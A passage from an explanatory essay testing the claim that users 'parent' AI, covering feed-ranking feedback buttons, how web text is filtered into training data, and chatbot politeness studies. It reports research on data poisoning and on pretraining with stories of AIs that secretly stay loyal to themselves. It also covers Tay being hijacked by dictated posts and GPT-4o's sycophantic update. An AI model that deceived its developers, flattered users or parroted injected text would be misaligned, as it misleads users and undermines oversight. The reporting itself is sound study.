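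Neither method had a reliably lasting effect. Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and after 200 videos of avoidance they let some accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped, the topic filled the feed again in all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two betting runs. Among accounts that had used the button, it did so in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run. Most people give in now and then, and TikTok may respond more to those lapses than to weeks of restraint.

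These numbers may not predict what happens to real people's feeds, because the accounts had a single interest, never liked or followed anything, and never found something else to watch. Gawdat wanted science and spirituality in place of the women doing squats, and someone who watches a replacement probably gets rid of the old topic faster. His claim that squats took over his "entire feed" also seems a little exaggerated. Fitness, the closest topic in the experiment, reached 38% of the feed after steady watching, which is a lot but not all of it.

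The rest of his advice is weaker. TikTok videos play without a click, and the app measures how long each one stays on the screen. A search also gives the system evidence, and the accounts in the experiment began their cooking activity with one. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test adverts, but if adverts work at all like other videos, letting one run to the end is evidence of interest and will bring more of the same. If the advertiser pays for each completed view, the money goes to the platform that showed it.

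### What the buttons do

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does this button work?*, a study that draws on 22,722 volunteers and about 568 million videos. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video, and Mozilla assigned them to groups at random. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, sent "Not interested", sent "Don't recommend channel", or removed the video from the viewing history. In the control group it sent nothing.

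Mozilla then paired each video that a volunteer had rejected with the videos YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if the two videos were too alike. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 2.3% of pairs in the control group were bad. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the bad recommendations, removing a video from the history 29%, a dislike 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla had chosen the reviewed pairs as likely to be bad, so these percentages are better for comparing the buttons than for describing YouTube as a whole.

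Mozilla was campaigning for better controls and asked its readers to sign a petition, so its verdict of "meager" was perhaps predictable. YouTube replied, in a statement reported by 9to5Google, that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This argument suits YouTube's interests, but De Kai has the same worry. A system that did exactly as its users told it might give them the one-sided diet he warns against.

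A later audit found YouTube's buttons far more effective. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then each use a single method to try to remove recommendations for it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average, compared with the 11% Mozilla had found.

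YouTube may have improved the button between the two tests, but the tests also differed in ways that would produce a gap. The automated accounts pressed the same button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they pleased, and some may have watched more of what they had rejected. Liu and colleagues also looked at the homepage, while Mozilla included the recommendations beside a playing video, where it found the buttons less effective. I wouldn't rely on either figure alone. A determined user can probably clear out a topic, but an ordinary user who presses a button once shouldn't expect much.

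Many people never press a feedback button. Of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed, and TikTok puts its version behind the share menu or a long press. With the heaviest users excluded, Mozilla's one-click button raised feedback from 23 to 50 signals per 1,000 videos. How often users, in their supposed role as parents, correct the system therefore depends partly on where the company puts the button.

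People who know about the controls often use them much as De Kai would like. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, participants described liking posts or following accounts to inform the algorithm, not just out of appreciation. One said that "Not interested" removed closely related posts but not loosely related ones, and she began using it less.

### One person's feed and everybody else's

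All these experiments measured how an account's activity changed its own feed. The parenting claim also requires evidence that one user's activity changes how the system treats other people, just as upbringing affects how a child treats others.

According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, X's system predicts what will interest a user next from the last 128 posts they engaged with. An active user could replace the whole list in a few days, but the list is used only for predictions about that user.

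The same behaviour also goes into the log of all users' reactions, where one person counts for very little. Suppose the company estimates the chance of a reply to an angry post by counting, which is far simpler than any real system. Out of 10,000 similar users, 500 replied, which gives 5%. If one of them stops replying, the estimate falls to 4.99%. If a like weighs 1 and a reply 10, the angry post's score drops from 0.54 to 0.539, still far above the calm post's 0.20. For the two posts to score the same, 340 of the 500 would have to stop replying. The company could also make the scores equal by cutting the weight of a reply from 10 to 1.5.

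Gawdat more or less concedes this. He writes that his habits make no difference "to the bigger picture" as long as only a minority shares them, which leaves open what a large group could do together. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book, argues that engaging with varied posts can get a reader out of an echo chamber but has little or no effect on how the algorithm behaves at scale. The reviewer calls this harm reduction rather than parenthood.

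A user can reach other people more directly by reposting something or sending it to a friend, who sees it regardless of what the model has learned. That is a good reason to be careful about what one shares, but it applied equally when people forwarded chain letters.

### What people click and what they say they want

De Kai fears that people are teaching the systems to give them "whatever makes us happy in the moment". *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) reports a less pleasant result from Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

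The comparison is useful because both lists reflect whom the user chose to follow, but only one reflects the ranking. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of the ratings, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06), but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological list (0.18).

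Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So the system accurately learned what people respond to, but for politics this differed from what they said they wanted. The comparison with parents is weaker here, because people are teaching the system something they would disown if asked.

Milli and colleagues also asked people which tweets they most wanted to see, and built a third list from each person's top ten. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The people who tell De Kai that they want balance may well mean it, yet people who rate one tweet at a time seem to choose their own side. Each participant had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by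 the engagement ranking, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list became much less hostile without dropping more tweets from the other side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study covered only a single moment. It is less certain whether a ranked feed changes people for longer. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election in which the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. But according to Nature Asia (2026), Gauthier and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 X users and found that turning on the ranked feed moved their political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The algorithm showed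 them more conservative and activist posts and ranked traditional news outlets lower. If that result holds up, X's feed changes the opinions of the same users whose behavior it learns from.

### Caleb Cain and Caolan Robertson

De Kai's main example of what goes wrong is Caleb Cain, whom YouTube videos led into the American conspiracy theories of QAnon and InfoWars. Deradicalisation specialists got him out five years later. De Kai pairs his story with that of Caolan Robertson, a young British video maker whom organisations such as InfoWars hired to attract viewers like Cain. Robertson learned that YouTube's system promoted controversial videos over more balanced, duller ones, and he made his videos accordingly. Both men now speak out against what they went through or took part in.

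The ranking formula explains this story better than the parenting comparison does. YouTube chose what its system would reward. Robertson worked out what that was and made videos to match, rather than setting a bad example that the system copied. Viewers like Cain supplied the evidence that such videos held attention.

It is harder to say how common such cases are. Li and Gao mention a 2020 audit by Ribeiro and colleagues that traced paths to radical channels through YouTube's recommendations. But a path can exist without many people taking it, and later researchers looked at what viewers did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used a panel's viewing records. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that subscriptions and links from other websites help bring resentful users to extremist channels. Milli and colleagues take this later work to mean that deliberate choice may explain much of the extreme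 viewing that people had blamed on the algorithm.

These findings don't clear YouTube of responsibility. A person may subscribe to a channel because the system recommended it once, and Milli and colleagues similarly note that Twitter users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. An average over many viewers also can't establish what happened to Cain. The findings weaken De Kai's account of the system as the culprit, but they strengthen his view that viewers share the responsibility, since many of them went looking for these channels. But if Cain had refused to watch, he would mainly have protected himself, and Robertson could have kept making the same videos for everyone else.

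## How public writing becomes training data

Someone who stops watching angry videos mainly changes their own feed, but public writing can have a wider effect because language models learn from text on the public web. De Kai told an audience at Georgetown University, "We are the training data." Moments later he addressed "those of you who work in AI" and said, "We control the training data," according to Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*. Both statements may be true, but probably of different people, since almost everybody who writes online supplies the text, while a few developers decide which of it a model gets.

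### From a forum to a model

Suppose a gardener on a public forum patiently explains to a beginner why the beginner's tomatoes keep splitting. Most AI developers publish too little for anyone to trace what happens to such a post. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical report on the model of that name, gives the number of documents left after each step of preparing the training data.

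First, Common Crawl, an organisation that has been copying web pages for 18 years, saves the forum page. The institute took 104 of Common Crawl's collections, which run to the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. Each document is a whole page, so the gardener's reply is kept with the one below it, in which a man calls the beginner an idiot.

Software strips out the page's menus and formatting and then applies a series of rules, none of which is based on how polite the writing is. It drops pages that come from known spam or adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, or aren't in English.

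The institute next removed copies. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact duplicates, largely because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly. The institute then looked for near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and kept the most recent version. Finally, it cut passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words) that appeared in several places, leaving at least one copy of each. These steps would remove most copies of a kind paragraph that someone pasted on a thousand websites in the hope of teaching a model.

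A small program then sorts the surviving pages into 24 topics, and another ranks the pages within each topic by quality. The institute trained the ranking program on examples of good and poor writing. The good examples came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult things in simple language, and from collections of chatbot-style conversations, some of them with real users. The poor examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. The gardener's writing would probably rank well, since a patient explanation is close to what the program ranks highly.

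Whether there is room for her writing depends on the mix of topics. The institute trained many very small models, each on a different mix, and used their test scores to predict which mix would work best. The winning mix contained far more science and software than the web does, which leaves less room for pages about tomatoes. Within each topic, the institute repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one of its examples, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

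| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl's collections | 252.6 billion |
| After the rules | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Only about 1% of the original documents were used to train the model, though most of the rest were spam or copies. About a third of the distinct pages left after the first steps were included in the training data. If the tomato thread is among them, the model learns from both the gardener's reply and the rude one.

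Before it finishes the base model, the institute adds a shorter training stage on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of specially prepared material. Nearly 6% comes from Reddit threads on academic subjects, which the institute converted into multiple-choice questions using another company's language model. A generous answer and a sneering one with the same facts would presumably become much the same question.

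### What developers choose to keep

Developers differ in what data they discard. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Swiss universities that was meant to respect the wishes of website owners, who can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Swiss team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to everything collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of the rest. The forum's owner makes this choice for everyone who posts there, so the gardener can't opt in, and she can opt out only by deleting her post before a crawler finds it.

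The Swiss team also trained classifiers in nine languages to recognise racial, sexual and religious prejudice, prejudice about disability, and violence or abuse, and removed the 5% of documents in each language that scored worst. Because the filter removes a fixed share, it would still discard 5% of the documents if everyone became kinder, and some insults that now count as mild would then be among the worst. The filter also does not distinguish between a civil page and a very kind one.

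*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another model, describes training a language model to find text that the developers' policies prohibit. The company therefore decides, based on its own policies, which public writing is unfit for its model.

Some evidence suggests that developers filter too much. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions, using models of many sizes. Models with more than about 330 million weights performed better with the raw text than with any filtered version, once they had trained for long enough. The models trained repeatedly on at most 10 billion tokens, so the result may not apply to a developer who has trillions to choose from. The experiments also measured the models' ability, not their manners. If the result holds at full scale, more of the public's ordinary writing would reach future models, including writing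 that filters now remove for being badly written.

The mix of topics in training data also depends on the tests developers use to choose it. The Allen Institute chose tests that favoured science, medicine, mathematics and code, and its mix reflected them. When it used tests that emphasised general questions, mathematics or coding instead, it got a different mix each time. A developer who tested small models for kindness would presumably get a kinder mix from the same web text. I know of no developer who has published such an experiment, and kindness is harder to score than arithmetic.

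### One person's share

We can estimate how much of a model's training data comes from one person. Someone who writes 200 words a day in public for ten years produces 730,000 words, or roughly a million tokens at an average of about one and a third tokens per English word.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an open collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. If it included all of this person's writing, that writing would make up one part in 15 million, the same share as one second in about 174 days. More recent collections are larger. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes one of 24 trillion tokens, and JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on 20.7 trillion, though that figure includes code, PDFs and machine-written text. The C4 dataset had only 160 billion tokens in 2019.

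| Collection | Tokens | Share of someone who wrote a million |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | 160 billion | 1 in 160,000 |
| *Olmo 3* | 5.93 trillion | 1 in 5.9 million |
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | 15 trillion | 1 in 15 million |
| *JoyAI-LLM Flash* | 20.7 trillion | 1 in 20.7 million |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 24 trillion | 1 in 24 million |

These shares are generous, since 200 words a day is a lot when private messages, which crawlers can't read, don't count. But a developer may use good pages more than once. If the Allen Institute had kept everything our writer produced and used it seven times, the writer's share of Olmo 3's mix would be about one in 850,000, and if it had thrown everything out as poor writing, the share would be zero. Whether a developer keeps and repeats someone's writing therefore affects their share far more than whether they wrote 200 words a day or 400.

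### Why influence doesn't follow share

Some text affects a model much more than its quantity suggests, so a share of one in 15 million does not necessarily mean no influence. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 unusual documents could affect models of very different sizes. A busy forum user writes 250 posts in a few months. If a few unusual documents can affect a model, perhaps a few kind people can too.

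Ordinary kindness in public writing has little effect on a model because it is so common. Training corrects the weights most when a word is unexpected. When someone writes "thank you for your help", the model may already give "help" a probability of 95%, so the correction is only 0.05 times the step size. If a strange word with a probability of 0.1% appeared there instead, the correction would be 0.999 times the step size, about 20 times as large. Hardly any other text would reverse the strange phrase's effect on the weights. Polite phrases and their rude alternatives already occur in millions of documents, so one more example barely changes the balance.

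The same reasoning applies to cruelty, which is common online. One more insult teaches a model about as little as one more thank-you. A parent's conduct is a large part of what a small child sees, but a model's training data contains so many examples of kindness and cruelty that no single person's conduct has much effect.

Text used late in training seems to have more effect for its size, and developers increasingly save their best material for the end. Because developers set the order, a member of the public can't arrange for a kind post to appear in the last 1% of training.

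### Kind and cruel writers

A text predictor learns to continue whatever text it is given, so it learns to imitate both the patient gardener and the man who calls beginners idiots. Which of them it imitates depends mostly on the preceding text, so even a large change in the tone of the web would not simply make a model kinder.

A hypothetical collection has 100 forum threads, each with an opening post and one reply. In 80 threads the opening post is polite, and 95% of the replies are polite too. The other 20 open with an insult, and only 10% of those get a polite reply. A model that learned by counting would learn both patterns. Adding 100 more threads like the polite ones raises polite replies from 78% of the total to 86.5%, so the model becomes more likely to reply politely when it isn't given the opening post. But if the opening post is an insult, the chance of a polite reply is still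 10%.

Suppose instead that ten people each find a new insulting post and answer it kindly. Twelve of the 30 insulting threads now have a polite reply, so the chance of a polite reply to an insult rises from 10% to 40%, whereas a hundred pleasant conversations did not change it. These cases are less separate in real models than in the example, because each weight helps to predict many kinds of text, so some of the extra politeness would probably carry over from one case to the other. Still, kindness seems likely to teach a model most where it is rare, in replies to people who don't deserve it, and writing those replies asks more of readers than saying "please" to a chatbot.

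In post-training, the developer then uses demonstrations and reward signals to select among the characters the model has learned to imitate. The model becomes likely to answer almost any prompt as the patient gardener would, and unlikely to answer like the man who calls people idiots. The gardener's writing helped the model learn patience, but so did the writing of millions of other patient people, and the model would have learned it without her.

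Cruel writing may also be useful as training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised 4chan's share from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step. More 4chan text made the raw models more toxic, as the parenting claim would predict.

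The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. In one test, they instructed the models to be respectful. In another, they shifted the models' internal signals away from a direction that corresponded to toxic text as the models generated their responses. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained on none. Li and colleagues think this is because a model trained on more abuse represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to remove without damaging anything else. Of the 50 words closest to the models' internal representation of toxicity, about 6 were toxic in the model trained only on clean text, and about 11 in the one trained on the most 4chan text.

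These models were small and the methods of correcting them fairly simple, so a commercial chatbot might not respond the same way. Li and colleagues call 25% exaggerated and don't recommend it. But the result complicates the case for asking the public to clean up its language for the sake of AI. Bad examples made the raw model worse, as they might make a child worse, but they also made it easier for the developer to turn it into a good one.

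### Stories about AI

What people write about AI may matter more than how polite they are online in general. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied how a model is affected by learning from text about how AI systems behave. The web contains plenty of this text, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its makers. A model that has to act as "an AI assistant" may fall back on what it has read about such assistants.

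The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of the documents to filter out most discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of other intelligent beings, such as the computer HAL in *2001*. The other two learned from the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which language models had written as news articles, lectures, stories and the like. One of these models got documents about AIs behaving badly in a dilemma, and the other got documents about AIs behaving well.

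The test consisted of 4,174 short dilemmas, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude drew 2,671 of the dilemmas from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers wrote artificial documents about these. They held back the rest, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer, before any post-training.

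| What the model learned from | Dilemmas the documents covered | Dilemmas they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much bigger effect than the bad ones, and they helped even with dilemmas the documents never mentioned. They also worked better than removing the subject altogether. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good stories, the AI considers the wrong action and explains why it won't take it. Removing the subject would leave a model without these examples to learn from.

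The benefit survived post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs gave the bad answer 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, as in the 4chan result. The researchers suggest that a fault may be easier to train away once a model has learned it clearly.

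There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The researchers say that choosing between two written answers is very different from acting, and models of this size can't do much acting. Each kind of model was trained only once. The post-training was also milder than large companies use, and its safety examples dealt with abuse by users rather than with treacherous AIs. Better post-training might have closed the gap. But Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which models, especially larger ones, tended to slip back towards what they had learned in pretraining.

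The study is the best evidence for the parenting claim, but it doesn't test that claim directly. It shows that the content of pretraining text can change a model's behavior. But the researchers varied stories about AI, not how kindly people treated each other. The result therefore doesn't show that a courteous gardening forum would change a model's answers about whether to deceive its makers. If anything, the people with the most influence may be those who write about AI. An interview in which Gawdat imagines a machine that solves global warming by getting rid of people is the sort of text the researchers' filter was meant to catch.

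The amount of text is also daunting. The stories about good AIs came to about 5.5 billion tokens, which is what 5,500 people would produce in ten years by writing 200 words a day about nothing else. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens, 1% would take 150,000 such people. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a larger model needs the same share or only the same amount. They did find a method that uses about a tenth as much text, added in the last 1% of training. After post-training, the resulting model gave the bad answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories ran throughout training. A developer can generate that much text and add it at that stage without involving the public.

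### Norman

In 2018 three MIT scientists, Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, presented what they called the world's first psychopath AI, named Norman after Norman Bates in Hitchcock's *Psycho*. According to MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, it was a captioning system, which describes pictures in words. The team trained it on captions from a Reddit forum devoted to real deaths, whose name they withheld. They then gave the Rorschach inkblot test to Norman and to a standard captioning system trained on a general collection of everyday pictures. Kessler (2018), in *MIT Scientists Create ‘Psychopath’ AI Named Norman*, calls Norman's interpretations of the blots "heinous".

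The Reddit users whose captions trained Norman didn't raise it, although its story seems to suit the parenting claim. They wrote the captions for one another, and Norman learned from them only because three researchers picked that forum and no other source. The standard system worked in the same general way but gave different results because somebody had picked different data for it. The MIT team wanted to make roughly this point. They write that when people call an algorithm unfair, the cause is often the biased data that someone gave it.

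It isn't quite clear what Norman was trained on. Kessler writes that the team showed it gruesome pictures from Reddit. Sophos (2018), a security company, reports that for ethical reasons the team avoided pictures of real people dying and instead paired the captions with randomly generated inkblots. MIT's own page mentions only captions. If Sophos is right, Norman had learned to describe inkblots as violent deaths before anyone tested it on inkblots, so the result was close to guaranteed. The demonstration is vivid, but it doesn't show much about how a few such captions among billions of others would affect a system.

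A modern language model's training data probably includes far worse text than Norman's did. It also includes a much wider range of text, so a developer can choose a better character for the model, while Norman had only one available.

### Whose training data

De Kai's "We are the training data" is literally true of the first stage of a language model's training. The Allen Institute describes the 5.9 trillion tokens of its main mix as natural data, and people wrote most of it. The model learns by imitating the public's explanations, arguments and jokes. The public's taste also influences the training, since the institute's idea of good writing came partly from strangers explaining things on Reddit's ELI5 forum.

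De Kai's slogan fits writers best, but his advice is mostly for people who click. In the passage from *Raising AI* that Georgetown quotes, he tells readers to click on stories from other cultures and to like or share respectful discussions. Giulio Prisco, in his enthusiastic Mindplex review *We are the training data* (2025), takes the slogan the same way and resolves to stop impulsively liking harmful posts. Likes train recommendation systems. In the web pages used to train a language model, a like appears at most as a number next to a post, and the software that extracts the text may well discard it.

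De Kai also told the Georgetown audience that they belonged to the last generation of humans who would get to parent AIs, because AIs in the labs would raise the next ones. The evidence partly supports this. In the 100-billion-token stage that follows Olmo 3's main pretraining, sources that its developer labels synthetic make up about 58% of the text, and the stories that improved the models of Tice and colleagues came entirely from other language models. People still wrote most of what those language models had learned from, so the public still influences newer models indirectly, but developers decide which text the newer models are trained on.

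## What chatbots learn from conversations and ratings

A user's conversation with a chatbot becomes context, which changes the replies that user gets. The developer also receives the conversation directly and may store it and use it in later training. If the user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the developer may turn the rating into a reward signal, which can change how a later model answers everybody.

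### Saying "please"

Gawdat asks readers to love the machines, which in practice largely means being polite to them. Researchers have mostly studied whether politeness makes chatbots' replies more accurate, and their results conflict.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote eight versions of the same request in English, Chinese and Japanese, from very polite to insulting, and asked native speakers to rank them. The English test had 5,700 multiple-choice questions. From the politest version to the rudest, GPT-3.5's score fell from 60% to 52%, and Llama 2's fell from 55% to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored about 76% with both versions and did best with one of intermediate politeness.

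Yin and colleagues think this shows that models reflect the human desire for respect. A simpler explanation is that a text predictor continues the text it is given, and people who have just been insulted tend to argue rather than answer exam questions. Some models may also have refused to answer, which would count as a wrong answer.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found the opposite with GPT-4o. The model answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the request began with something like "Would you be so kind", and 84.8% when it began with something like "You poor creature". But the test had only 50 questions, so the gap is only two questions. Repeating the test ten times showed that the gap was fairly stable for those questions, but it gives little evidence about others.

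The same researchers repeated the test in February 2026 and the gap disappeared, with scores of 82.2% for very polite requests and 82.6% for very rude ones. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) also reports a larger test of four models, with 570 questions and added prompts that used gushing flattery or threatened to destroy the model.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
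|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

No tone works best for every model. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest when threatened. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worse when the request praised its wisdom than when the request threatened it with death, which is evidence against the idea that affection helps.

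Other studies also find small or inconsistent effects. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested three models on 1,446 questions. Rudeness made two of them less accurate in some humanities subjects, but the effect mostly vanished when the researchers pooled the subjects. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that politeness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and that it is hard to predict which. Politeness may save money, since *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that impolite requests produced replies about 14 tokens longer on average.

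None of these results shows that polite users make a model kinder. The experiments measured replies from models whose weights stayed fixed, so the prompts didn't change the models. Dobariya and Kumar also sent their questions through the API, which lets other programs use a model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train on API text by default, so their insults were probably never used to train GPT-4o.

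To test Gawdat's advice properly, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on chats with polite users and another on chats with rude users, then compare how the two copies treat strangers. The politeness studies did not include this training.

### Tay and Alice

Gawdat's evidence that chatbots pick up bad behavior from users includes Microsoft's Tay and Yandex's Alice, which both embarrassed their makers soon after release.

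Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to sound like an American teenager, on Twitter in March 2016 and promised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Much of the worst material came from users who noticed that Tay would obey the instruction "repeat after me" and dictated what they wanted it to post. This required no learning, because Tay was only copying words from the context into its reply.

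Repetition doesn't explain everything Tay wrote. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Nobody seems to have dictated this reply. Tay may have picked up the association from its users that day or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked, but it never published enough technical detail to settle the question.

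Alice is a voice assistant that the Russian search company Yandex launched in October 2017. About two weeks later, users posted screenshots in which it seemed to approve of Stalin's terror and of wife-beating. Gawdat's account suggests that users had corrupted it. But Yandex had trained Alice's small talk in advance on a large body of Russian text, and two weeks left little time for users' conversations to change the weights. More likely, people asked leading questions and drew out opinions that the model had learned before its release. If so, Alice is more like Norman, the captioning system that learned from a gruesome forum, than like a well-raised child who fell into bad company.

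Tay's behavior therefore came partly from learning from users, though nobody outside Microsoft can say how much, and Alice's behavior probably didn't come from learning from users.

### Whose chats companies train on

In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let people keep their chats out of training, but users usually have to find and change a setting.

OpenAI may train on conversations in the personal versions of ChatGPT by default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" and still keep their chat history. Memory has a separate setting, so someone can let ChatGPT remember that they are vegetarian without letting OpenAI train on the conversation, or allow training with memory turned off.

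Google's equivalent setting is called Keep Activity. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when the setting is on, Google uses chats to train its models, and human reviewers read some of them. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. When the setting is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. In March 2025, Google said an earlier version of the setting was on by default for adults.

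Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users explicitly allowed it. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) presents the new policy as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The pop-up's design supports Wheeler's description, since it had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On", according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

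| Company | Default for personal chats | How to refuse | What a rating does after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training allowed | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | The whole conversation may go into training |
| Google | Training allowed for adults (2025 notice) | Turn off Keep Activity | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Anthropic | User chooses, with the switch preset to "On" in 2025 | Turn off the training setting | Anthropic keeps the feedback for five years |

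Meta has offered less choice. In April 2025 it announced that it would train its models on European adults' public posts and their conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, and it gave them a form to object. Americans had no equivalent. Later that year it announced that, in most of the world, it would also use conversations with Meta AI to recommend posts and choose adverts, so someone who chats about hiking may see adverts for boots.

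These terms affect who the "parents" are. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude their business products by default, so most of what people ask a chatbot at work never reaches the training data. The conversations used for training are more likely to come from people who use personal accounts and leave the settings alone. De Kai wants people to teach AI deliberately, but many of them probably don't know that their conversations are used to train it.

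According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off the model improvement setting doesn't remove a person's data from models Anthropic has already trained or from training that has already begun.

### What a stored chat teaches

Companies say much less about how they use the chats than about whether they use them. Developers typically train a model to produce only the assistant's replies in a conversation, with the user's words as context, because they want it to write like the assistant and not like the user.

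Suppose a man types "How long do I boil an egg, you idiot?" and the chatbot politely tells him eight minutes. If the company trains on this exchange in the usual way, the model becomes slightly more likely to answer insults politely, even though the man set a bad example. Conversely, if a courteous user receives a wrong answer and nobody filters it out, training on that exchange may make the model more likely to repeat the error.

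A company can also use a reviewer's reply in place of the chatbot's. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or of poor quality, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. The user then supplies only the question, and the reviewer decides how the chatbot should have behaved.

Conversations containing the worst conduct may be used to train a different model. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review even without the user's permission, including to train models that help it detect violations of its rules. An abusive chat can therefore help train a filter to recognise abuse without making Claude abusive.

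### The GPT-4o update

Users influence a model more through ratings than through messages, because a rating marks which replies the model should give more often. The clearest public example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

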